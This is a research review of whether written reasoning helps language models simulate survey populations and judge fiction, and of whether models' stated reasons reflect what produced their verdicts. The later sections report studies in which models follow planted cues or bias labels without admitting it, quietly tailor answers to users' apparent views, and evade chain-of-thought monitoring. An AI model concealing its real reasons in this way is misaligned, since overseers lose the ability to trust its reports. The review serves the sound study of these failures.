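Researchers increasingly use language models in place of survey respondents, often to measure the spread of answers. They usually describe a person by traits such as age, education and religion, and ask the model to answer as that person would. A model can do this well for individuals and still misrepresent the population. If 80% of a group voted for one party, the best guess for every member is a vote for that party. Each guess has an 80% chance of being right, but the simulated group votes unanimously.

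Careful reasoning could hide more of the disagreement among people by leading the model to the most plausible answer every time. Real people are less predictable. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a strong Democrat from California who reported voting for Donald Trump in 2016, a vote that no one would sensibly infer from that profile.

A model's accuracy in predicting individuals' answers is therefore a poor guide to how well its answers match a population's. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SocioBench*, had models answer as 5,000 people from an international survey. Turning thinking on raised accuracy by 0.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.9 for Qwen3-32B. A reasoning model built on Llama scored 38.5%, and its ordinary counterpart scored 38.4%. These tiny gains do not show whether the overall distribution of answers became more realistic.

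Studies that compare distributions of answers find that reasoning has mixed effects or does harm. Ahnert and colleagues used ten open models to generate 32 million answers to questions about American and German politics. Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, have a thinking mode. Turning it on did not consistently bring their answers closer to those of population groups, and sometimes made the match worse.

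Compared with choosing an answer at once, a few lines of prompted reasoning made predictions for individuals a little worse in three of the four surveys, but brought the predicted distributions for groups a little closer to the real ones in three of the four. So reasoning does not always narrow the range of answers in a simulated population. Asking the model to state a probability for every answer matched groups most reliably, which agrees with what Ni and colleagues found for raters.

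In *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference between direct answers and prompted reasoning on questions about gender, politics and religion. With reasoning, the simulated answers were closer to the real distribution in five of nine comparisons and further away in four. Both methods tended to produce the same opinion whatever the person's background.

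A chain of thought can mention a person's background without using it. In one case, a man born in the 1970s, with a middling education, had agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. The model's reasoning mentioned his age, his schooling and past norms that favoured boys, but it then predicted that he would strongly disagree, on the grounds that he valued equality.

Yu and colleagues tried to correct this by having models collect several claims about each feature of the person before answering. The answers became more varied, but accuracy did not improve overall. On half the questions, the claims all took the same side for every kind of person, so collecting several did little to help.

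*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of harm. It used an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. Shoppers had said whether they would buy instant noodles under 12 different promotions, which brand they would choose and how many packs they would buy. Ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered as shoppers with similar profiles, using no reasoning, free reasoning or reasoning that followed a set structure. The more explicit reasoning the prompts asked for, the less closely the models' answers matched the distribution of human answers. This held across model families and sizes.

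Even apart from reasoning, the models had trouble matching the spread of human answers. If half of all shoppers buy one pack and half buy nine, a model that always answers five gets the average right but every shopper wrong. Moon and colleagues measured how many packs, on average, each simulated answer would have to move to reproduce the human distribution. The figure was 1.47 for the best model, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that ignored the promotions and reused the combined human answers for every one. On brand choice, however, several models easily beat that baseline. One set of noodle promotions is a narrow basis for a general claim, but the results are a reason not to judge simulated shoppers by their averages.

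*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with published findings about how people handle online privacy. Each model averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or more capable models did not reliably do better. Scores rose when models were prompted to weigh privacy downsides against benefits as a person with limited attention would, exceeding 95 on some tests. That supports the view that the kind of reasoning matters, because people often use rough shortcuts to decide about privacy, and a model that reasons carefully by default is unlikely to imitate those shortcuts.

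## Whether reasoning helps a model judge writing

Researchers have studied creative writing more closely than any other matter of taste. In one large experiment, model graders agreed with readers less often when they reasoned first. In another, a model trained to reason was the best grader by a wide margin. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the second has not held up well.

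### Stories ranked by upvotes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its data from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post premises, others reply with short stories, and readers upvote the stories they like. Each item in the dataset is a pair of stories, and the one with more upvotes counts as better.

Raw upvotes can mislead, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair of stories only if both had at least 10 upvotes, the counts differed by at least 25%, and the winner was the newer story. An older story has had more time to collect votes. The winner was still longer in 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter winners balanced. This left 43,827 pairs for training, all from before 2023, and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

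Three kinds of grader were trained on these pairs. The best scalar model matched the upvotes 78% of the time. A generative model that replied with a single letter, A or B, did about as well, but one that wrote an explanation before the letter reached only 72%. This comparison is cleaner than most because the graders used similar base models and the same pairs.

Fein and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning adds "textual noise" when a model judges a story. They also examined explanations by untrained graders and found that those discussing the plot led to the right verdict 14.8 points more often. Most other features of the explanations made little difference. The plot result doesn't test whether reasoning adds noise, because pairs of stories with an obvious difference in plot may be easier to judge.

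### Where the six points could have gone

The reasoning graders were trained to imitate explanations from GPT-4.1, which agreed with the upvotes on only 70% of the test pairs. Fein and colleagues do not specify whether GPT-4.1 was shown which story had more upvotes when it wrote them. If it wasn't, roughly three in ten explanations probably favored the story with fewer upvotes. If it was, the explanations were rationalizations, and a grader that imitates them learns to justify a given verdict but not to judge the stories itself.

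Imitation also trains a grader on its whole explanation, so if it writes a paragraph before its verdict, most of the training goes into sounding like GPT-4.1, whereas a grader that answers with one letter is trained only on that letter. Reinforcement learning avoids this by rewarding the verdict, which seems to matter for judging stories. In *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), graders that wrote out their reasoning learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The second stage raised their agreement with expert labels by 4.9 to 6.3 points, about as much as the LitBench graders lost by reasoning.

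Li and colleagues, whose EnGRICH method rewards good critiques, found further evidence against imitation. In one comparison, they trained models to imitate human critiques, which lowered agreement on LitBench from 62.8% to 60.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 67.0% to 63.8% for Gemma3-12B. Those critiques came from a general dataset of chatbot replies, so the drop could also be due to their poor match with fiction. The same training helped slightly on a second test of writing quality.

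In LitBench, graders that reasoned first improved as the models got larger, reaching 74%, while those that answered with only a letter did not improve significantly. If words could not express what makes a story good, larger models should have had the same trouble. This suggests that the problem was bad explanations rather than explaining itself, but the trend covers only a few model sizes, so the evidence is weak.

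Alternatively, the direct graders may have been better at predicting Reddit votes but no better at judging stories. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that people upvote partly for social reasons, and that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-class. A model trained on 44,000 pairs can learn any feature that predicts popularity on the forum, including ones no one would give as a reason for liking a story. Writing an explanation about imagery and tension could lead the grader to rely less on those features, which would lower its score without making it a worse judge of stories.

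To see whether the training helped beyond Reddit, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Their scalar grader picked the best and worst, and 46 people compared the two. People preferred the story the grader rated best 57% of the time and the one it rated worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained grader on the Reddit pairs, predicted these choices no better than chance. The training did help beyond Reddit, but a 16-point margin between the best and worst of 64 stories is modest. Fein and colleagues did not run this test on the graders that reasoned first.

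### The grader that scored 81.8%

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate taste. Their dataset, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres, from poetry to advertising copy. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and a filter removed any with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the dataset if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different.

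The pairs are less closely matched than this suggests. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so a grader that favors long texts would have an advantage. Under the scoring guide, a text can also get a 1 for being in the wrong language or following a rigid template. Some pairs may therefore differ in ways that have little to do with taste.

These are the results for five of the graders, as the percentage of pairs on which each agreed with the annotators:

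| Grader | Reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, built on Qwen2.5, 7B | Yes | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1, built on a DeepSeek model, 14B | Yes | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1, built on a DeepSeek model, 7B | Yes | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | No | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | No | 53.1 | 52.0 |

Ying and colleagues infer that judging taste may require written-out reasoning. Their summary gives 81.8% as the accuracy of generative reward models in general, but only one of the three generative models reached it. The other two were no better in English than RM-Mistral, a scalar model, even though they started from models that had already learned long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. If reasoning explained the high score, those two should also have scored high.

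The high score is doubtful. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 59.8% for the same grader on the same benchmark, 22 points lower. The two papers report similar scores for the smaller DeepSeek-based version, 57.4% and 56.8%, so the benchmark is probably not the cause of the gap. The gap may come from the order in which the texts were shown. On a different benchmark, the Qwen2.5-based grader scored 81.8% with the replies in one order and 69.9% in the other. If the test that produced the high score always showed the preferred text in the favorable position, that could have inflated the result.

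Large differences between genres are also hard to interpret. Ying and colleagues take them as a sign that graders rely on shallow cues, but the scores on Chinese poetry, where one model got 18.2% and another 81.8%, come from two and nine correct answers out of 11.

### Fourteen graders with no special training

Ying and colleagues also tested 14 general-purpose models, which averaged 53.9% accuracy. The correlation between a model's reasoning ability and its accuracy was 0.08. Doubao-1.5-Pro, which does not reason at length, had the highest English score, 68.7%, while o3 at high effort scored 48.1%.

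With only 14 models, the study could easily have missed a correlation as strong as 0.5. Ying and colleagues also list DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini as standard models, although both are reasoning models. And they asked every model to justify its choice, so the models without a thinking mode may have reasoned a little too. The result doesn't support the claim that reasoning improves judgments of writing, but it is only weak evidence that reasoning makes no difference.

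Fein and colleagues' untrained graders allow a more closely matched comparison. All of them had to explain before choosing, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the upvotes on 71% of pairs, compared with 70% for DeepSeek-V3. Long reasoning seems to have added almost nothing beyond what a short explanation provided.

### Training matters more than reasoning

The two headline findings could both be true. Fein and colleagues added imitated explanations to graders trained on stories, whereas Ying and colleagues compared finished graders that differed in their base models, their training data and much else. Here are the main comparisons between graders that write no reasons and graders that reason first:

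| Source of the comparison | Human standard | No written reasons | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit upvotes | 78% | 72% |
| Li and colleagues | Reddit upvotes | 69.8% (UltraRM, 13B) | 65.1% (RM-R1, 14B) |
| Ying and colleagues | Annotators' scores, English | 62.6% (best scalar model) | 81.8% (59.8% in the later test) |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Expert labels | 54.1% | 64.5% to 68.3% |

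Only the first row compares models trained on the same pairs. In the second, the scalar model did better than RM-R1 on stories but worse on average across seven benchmarks. *RMGAP* (2026) found a similar contrast. Its generative verifier was less accurate on writing (62.4%) than on reasoning tasks (65.7%), while a leading scalar model was more accurate on writing (67.7%) than on reasoning tasks (65.9%). The paper suggests that superficial differences in phrasing and format distract generative graders when texts are long.

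Training on the right kind of data matters more than any of these differences. In LitBench, an untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with the upvotes on 60% of pairs. Qwen graders trained on the Reddit stories to answer with a letter reached about 78%, a gain of about 18 points, while adding explanations lowered agreement by 6 points. *StoryAlign* (2026) also concludes that judging stories takes dedicated training, after the best existing grader it tested, GPT-4o, reached only 66.3%.

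A fair test of reasoning would use reinforcement learning to train two copies of one model on the same story pairs, with one answering directly and the other reasoning first. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment on general preferences, and the grader that reasoned scored about four points higher. None of these studies did this for fiction. The best available evidence is that learning explanations by imitation makes a model worse at grading stories, but it doesn't show whether learning to reason through reinforcement would also make it worse.

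### When the writer does the reasoning

A related question is whether reasoning models write better stories, and whether graders can tell. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of stories, each about 500 words long. In each pair, a reasoning model and an ordinary model wrote from the same premise. Seven English and psychology undergraduates read every pair without knowing which model wrote which story. They chose the better story overall and on five qualities: authenticity, empathy, engagement, how much it provoked emotion, and narrative complexity.

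The automated grader combined Llama and Qwen models. It rated each story separately from 1 to 5 on the five qualities, and the story with the higher average counted as its preference. It wrote out its reasoning for only one quality, narrative complexity, so the study is mainly about the writer's reasoning.

| Reasoning model and its counterpart | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | 95% interval | Pairs in which the grader preferred it |
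|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic effort, and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43–78% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high effort, and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 46–81% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 27–58% | 95% |

Overall, readers gave the reasoning models 55.2% of their votes, while the grader preferred those models' stories in 98.3% of pairs. Every interval for the readers' votes includes 50%, so readers did not clearly favor either kind of model. The DeepSeek comparison is more informative about reasoning because R1 and V3 share a base model, while GPT-5 and GPT-4o differ in many undisclosed ways. *R2-Write* (2026) suggests that reasoning might do little for a model's writing because the checking and backtracking that help reasoning models in mathematics are largely missing from their reasoning about open-ended writing.

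The contrast between 55.2% and 98.3% exaggerates the grader's error, because 55.2% is a share of votes and 98.3% is a share of pairs. If 60% of readers preferred GPT-5's story in every pair, a grader that always picked the more popular story would choose GPT-5's story every time. The average difference in the grader's ratings was also small, at 0.41 points on the five-point scale.

The comparison between DeepSeek's V3 and R1 is better evidence of a bias. Readers tended to prefer V3's stories, but the grader preferred R1's in 19 of 20 pairs and agreed with the majority of readers in only 30% of pairs. In one pair, all seven readers chose V3's story, but the grader chose R1's.

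Sentence length may explain part of the bias. Stories with shorter sentences tended to get higher engagement ratings (a correlation of −0.70), and GPT-5 wrote much shorter sentences than GPT-4o. But R1 and V3 wrote sentences of almost the same length, so something else must explain the grader's preference for R1. A bias like this could inflate the scores that automated graders give to stories by reasoning models.

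### One grader with and without a chain of thought

While choosing their grader, the researchers also ran a small test of whether reasoning would help it. They gave Llama 3.1 70B ten example ratings and had it rate about 78 older stories, with and without a chain of thought. The table shows the rank correlation between its ratings and human ratings.

| Quality | Direct rating | Chain of thought |
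|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.561 | 0.499 |
| Provoking emotion | 0.702 | 0.627 |
| Empathy | 0.671 | 0.658 |
| Engagement | 0.387 | 0.356 |
| Narrative complexity | 0.568 | 0.664 |
| Average | 0.578 | 0.561 |

Reasoning helped with narrative complexity, which a reader can analyze by counting plot threads and turns, but it lowered the correlation for the four qualities that depend more on a reader's feelings. This is consistent with the idea that explaining harms the judgments people find hardest to explain. But with so few stories, differences of this size could be due to chance.

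The chain of thought also made the same model less one-sided about the 60 new pairs. With ties split evenly, it favored the reasoning model's story in 78% of comparisons, down from 90% with direct ratings. Readers favored that story in 58%. Part of the drop came from more frequent ties. On authenticity, the model gave both stories the same rating in 52 of 60 pairs.

### What a loose human standard can settle

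The seven readers barely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, averaged 0.070. On overall preference, two readers chose the same story 51.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

This limits how well any grader can do. If a share *p* of readers prefer one story, two readers picked at random agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 51.9% corresponds to a *p* of about 0.6. Even a grader that always picked the more popular story would therefore match an individual reader only about 60% of the time. The LitBench graders could reach 78% because each label pooled the votes of many readers and because Fein and colleagues removed pairs with close vote counts.

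Pooling helps less with seven readers. The researchers estimate the reliability of the seven-reader average at 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, with estimates ranging from 0.62 for empathy to 0.12 for narrative complexity. A different seven readers could easily reach a different majority verdict on one pair. The votes are still good enough to detect a strong and consistent bias in a grader, but not to determine which of two good graders is better or to detect a small advantage for reasoning.

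The reason the readers disagreed is less clear. The September 2026 version of *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* left open whether the cause was a rubric that cannot separate close pairs, real differences in taste, or noise. The November version argues that the readers' tastes differed. One reader preferred the reasoning models' stories 80% of the time and another 37%, and for six of the seven readers, the overall choice closely followed at least one of the five qualities.

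The first of those facts suggests stable differences between readers. The second is weaker evidence, because someone who picks a story almost at random may then rate it higher on everything. Showing readers some of the same pairs again weeks later would help separate taste from noise, because a reader with a real preference should mostly choose the same story twice.

Readers of fiction can agree when the difference is large enough. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (2026), two readers compared a human and a machine translation of excerpts from 15 books. They preferred the same version of the whole excerpt for only six books. On shorter passages they agreed 64% of the time, and 80% of the time when both thought one version significantly better. A benchmark built from passages where both readers have a strong preference would give a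 firmer standard for testing whether reasoning helps a grader, but it would reveal little about close calls, where readers' tastes differ most.

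## Whether the stated reasons produce the verdict

When a grader explains why it prefers one story to another, the explanation may not be what produced the preference. Critics of written reasoning make three different claims here, and each needs its own evidence:

- **The model reaches its verdict first and writes reasons to fit.** To show this, researchers have to find that the verdict is fixed before the reasoning starts, or that it stays the same when the reasoning changes.
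- **The reasoning changes the verdict for the worse.** This takes a comparison of verdicts with and without reasoning, like most of the experiments described so far.
- **The reasons persuade whoever reads them, sound or not.** This takes a comparison between readers who see the reasons and readers who see only the answer.

Reasoning cannot spoil a verdict that the model has already settled, so rationalization and harm are rival explanations of any single answer.

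### How people explain their own choices

Psychologists raised similar doubts about people long ago. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers favored the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason. In a 2005 experiment on *choice blindness*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph. Most people missed the switch and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. This shows how easily people produce reasons for a choice they never made, though the reasons they give for their real choices could still be accurate.

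Haidt (2001) argued that quick intuitions produce most moral judgments and that reasoning mainly defends them afterwards. The main reply is that reasoning does sometimes change minds. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) gave people either a strong or a weak argument in defense of a harmless case of incest. The strong argument made people more accepting, but only if they had time to think before answering.

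### Planting a cue

The usual test for models resembles the stockings experiment:

1. The model answers a question.
2. It answers the question again with an irrelevant cue in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is A."
3. The researchers keep the cases in which the answer moved to the one the cue suggested.
4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they planted cues, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, and found that models followed the cues without ever mentioning them.

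Models trained to reason are better at acknowledging what changed their answers, but how much better varies widely. According to Young, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, and their acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. When the hint was a user's opinion, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time.

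These rates depend on how the cases are classified. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, and for hints about a user's opinion, some classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but a gap of 50 points is too large to be explained by the choice of classifier.

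*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an objection by Zaman and Srivastava that a chain of thought may omit a cue because it is incomplete rather than unfaithful. No written account can list everything that affected an answer. But someone who reads the reasoning to find out what affected the answer will miss the cue either way.

Models can also reason unfaithfully without a planted cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) checked responses to ordinary questions for signs of this, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and defending it with a different argument each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. Models trained to reason were generally more faithful, but not entirely so.

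Most of these questions have right answers, but Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested something closer to opinion. They asked 15 open models about matters such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included signs of the user's politics or ethics. The answers matched the user's apparent views 43% to 58% of the time, depending on how the signs appeared. Every model was less likely to write that it had decided to tailor its answer when it had to infer the user's views from material such as emails than when it read a plain summary of them.

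An answer can match the user's side by coincidence, so the match rate alone doesn't show that the signs of the user's view influenced the model. Each question appeared with signs pointing each way, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would have matched the user half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the signs, but some of the silent matches may still be coincidences.

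### Labels that sway a grader

Two studies applied the cue test to graders. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash compare 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench. They attached made-up labels to the two texts in each pair, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but 42% with the dates swapped. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when the labels credited it to a human and the second to a language model, and 61% after the swap. None of the explanations mentioned a label.

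Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six graders and more labels in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Swapping labels shifted verdicts by an average of about 23 points on stories and 18 on factual answers, but the explanations mentioned the label 2% of the time for stories and 10% for factual answers. The researchers conclude that graders rely more on hidden shortcuts when the criteria are open-ended.

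The results for the date label complicate this. The table gives them for five of the six graders.

| Grader | Shift on factual answers (points) | Explanations mentioning the date | Shift on stories (points) | Explanations mentioning the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
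| Llama3-70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

All five graders shifted more on factual answers than on stories, so subjective tasks do not make graders more suggestible in every respect. Gemma and Qwen account for almost all of the difference in how often explanations mentioned the date. Mentioning a label also doesn't prove that it influenced the verdict. On factual answers, Gemma mentioned the author's supposed race in 25% of its explanations and Qwen in 46%, but swapping the race labels moved their verdicts by no more than three points.

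Both studies had the grader give its verdict first and a brief reason second, so the reasons could not have produced the verdicts. The results show that a grader swayed by a label can still give a sensible explanation in terms of quality, but they don't cover graders that reason before deciding.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested procedures that put reasoning first. Their graders compared a summary by a language model with one by older software, with true labels, false labels or none. When a false label left the verdict unchanged, they also checked whether the wording of the explanation still moved towards the label. Labels had a substantial effect overall, but it shrank markedly when graders first had to write notes on each criterion with quotations from the source, then score the summaries from those notes alone, without editing them. This fits the view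 that the kind of reasoning matters, although a grader can ignore labels and still judge badly.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Another test measures when the model settles on its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut off chains of thought at each sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing early, the model probably wrote the rest of the reasoning after reaching its verdict.

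The same paper warns against treating such reasoning as automatically unfaithful. A doctor who recognizes a rash at a glance can still explain truthfully which features led to the diagnosis. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning least often changed a model's answer when the model started with a strong belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more common when its initial belief was weak.

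In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used the internal states of five small models, taken at the last token before reasoning began, to predict each model's final answers to yes/no questions. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

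| Task | AUC across the five models | Accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, direct → chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Is this behavior socially acceptable? | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% → 88.6% |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% → 87.8% |
| Is this sports statement plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% → 89.0% |
| Does this conclusion follow? | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% → 89.6% |

The prediction was most accurate on tasks where reasoning added least. For social acceptability, the only one of the four tasks that depends on people's opinions, the answer was almost perfectly predictable before the model wrote any reasoning.

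However, a model may not have settled on an answer even when that answer is predictable. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied puzzles in which Qwen3.5-4B considered several candidates in writing. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, its internal state predicted that candidate 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. A method like Cox and colleagues' might therefore detect what the model is about to write rather than a decision it has already made. For example, if the model's reasoning opens with "It is rude to", the next few words nearly give away the verdict. But Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a model with its thinking mode on, so the problem does not affect every such result.

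Cox and colleagues also pushed the models' internal states towards the opposite answer. This often changed the answer, and the models sometimes invented facts to support it, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. But the researchers kept pushing throughout the reasoning, so the experiment does not show that the models' internal state before the reasoning had already determined the answer.

Their simplest test is more informative. When they replaced the reasoning with dots, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with a misleading argument, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model. The models did not need their reasoning to answer those questions, but they often followed a bad argument when given one. Bad reasoning can therefore lead a model away from a good answer it could have given without reasoning.

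In larger models, the timing depends on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B on questions that mostly require recall and on graduate-level science questions. On the recall questions, the final answer could be read from the model's internal state long before another model could infer it from the text. On the science questions, the gap was smaller, especially in R1. Stopping the models once their internal confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on recall questions and up to 30% on science questions, with similar accuracy.

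Some of the apparent deliberation was genuine. Backtracking and stated realizations appeared almost only in responses where the internal prediction also shifted a good deal. A quick judgment of taste seems more like recall than like graduate physics, but that is an extrapolation, because Boppana and colleagues tested only questions with right answers.

### An evaluation that the reasoning serves

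If a model can reach a verdict before it gives reasons, its internal states must represent that verdict. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They then found the direction along which the model's internal states varied most from one statement to another. A statement's position along this direction correlated at 0.89 with the model's choice. The same direction separated positive words from negative ones, and true statements from false ones on simple matters such as the order of letters in the alphabet. Lu, Song and Wang call this direction the *valence-assent axis* because it combines how good something is with whether the model agrees with it.

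Pushing the model along this axis changed both its verdict and its reasons. When pushed towards a wrong answer about whether "ice" comes before "house" in the alphabet, the model wrote that *i* comes before *h*. On a question about toads and frogs, its reasoning focused on their differences when it was pushed towards "no" and on their biological relationship when it was pushed towards "yes". The second example is more worrying for anyone who reads a model's reasons, because both arguments can use true facts.

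On debatable claims, such as that aliens have visited Earth, pushing the model along the axis could turn its argument from skeptical to supportive. Even at the strongest setting, another model rated 67% of the opposing arguments and 37% of the supporting ones as factually correct and consistent with their conclusion. The claims included conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, which is probably why it was easier to argue soundly against them. Lu and colleagues found the axis in all eight models they tested and compare its effect to motivated reasoning in people.

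The experiment shows that an internal evaluation can steer the reasoning, but the researchers intervened to make this happen. It also leaves open whether the reasons help produce the verdict, since the intervention could change the verdict by changing the argument. Intervening only before the model starts to reason would help separate these possibilities. Lu and colleagues have not yet tested judgments of beauty.

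Evidence on moral reasoning is mixed. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models overwhelmingly justified their moral choices in the language of mature ethical principle, regardless of model size or prompt. In some models, the justification did not match the chosen action. When a model gives similar-sounding reasons across dilemmas, readers can learn little from them about what determined its choices.

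In *Principled Under Pressure*, by contrast, models that first thought about what was at stake were less likely to choose an action that broke a norm, even when they had no incentive to break it. Llama-3.1 made such choices about 30% as often as it did after an unrelated thinking task of the same length, and OLMo-3 about 72% as often. In these cases, the reasoning did produce part of the choice.

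### When another model reads the reasons

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tests the remaining claim, which is about the reader of the reasoning. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got only 23.2% right. Ten graders marked each answer as right or wrong, first seeing only the answer and then seeing Qwen's reasoning as well. The table shows results for five of the graders.

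| Grader | Answers marked right, without → with reasoning | Grader's accuracy, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8% → 88.0% | 58.2% → 33.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.4% → 79.0% | 54.0% → 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% → 41.2% | 74.0% → 74.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8% → 35.4% | 63.4% → 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% → 18.8% | 75.8% → 84.0% |

The reasoning badly misled the weaker graders. The stronger ones did as well as before or better, but only Claude was right more often than a grader that rejected every answer, which would have been right 76.8% of the time. Part of Claude's gain came from being stricter with every answer. After seeing the reasoning, it accepted 8% of the wrong answers, down from 29%, and 56% of the right ones, down from 91%.

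The same tendency to accept answers too readily can produce high grading accuracy when most answers are right. On school arithmetic, where Qwen3-8B got 94% of the answers right, its accuracy as a grader rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it was given the reasoning, because it marked 99% of the answers right.

Graders found better-written reasoning more persuasive. When DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers and reasoning, every grader accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning. In a separate test, Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts at the start of Qwen's reasoning and left the answers unchanged. The share of answers that GPT-4o accepted fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. Incoherent reasoning is some evidence of a bad answer, but not when researchers add the incoherence afterwards.

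These graders gave their verdicts without reasoning of their own, and a grader that worked out its own answer first might be harder to sway. The tests also covered only facts and mathematics. Judgments of taste have no answer key to check an argument against. Being persuaded is also less clearly a mistake there, since a good critic can help people notice something they had missed in a poem.

### What an overseer can learn from the reasoning

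AI developers already use models to check other models' chains of thought for misbehavior. The case for this is strongest when a model cannot do a task without written steps, because the text then has to contain intermediate results. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that supports such monitoring. Baker and colleagues found that monitors reading the reasoning of leading models reliably caught them cheating on coding tasks. Emmons and colleagues argued that earlier monitoring failures occurred on tasks where the model did not need its reasoning.

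A language model can usually make a quick judgment of taste or value without writing out steps. The small models in Cox and colleagues' study judged social acceptability about as well without them. The reasons a model gives for such a verdict may be accurate, but they are weaker evidence of what produced it, because the model could have reached the same verdict without writing them.

Even when a model needs its reasoning to reach a verdict, that reasoning can leave out something important. Bürger and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B descriptions of thyroid patients to diagnose, then removed one fact at a time. If *p*₁ is the share of diagnoses that were correct with the fact included and *p*₀ the share without it, then at least (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ of the correct diagnoses made with the fact depended on it. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, at least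 a fifth of the correct diagnoses it made with the fact depended on that fact.

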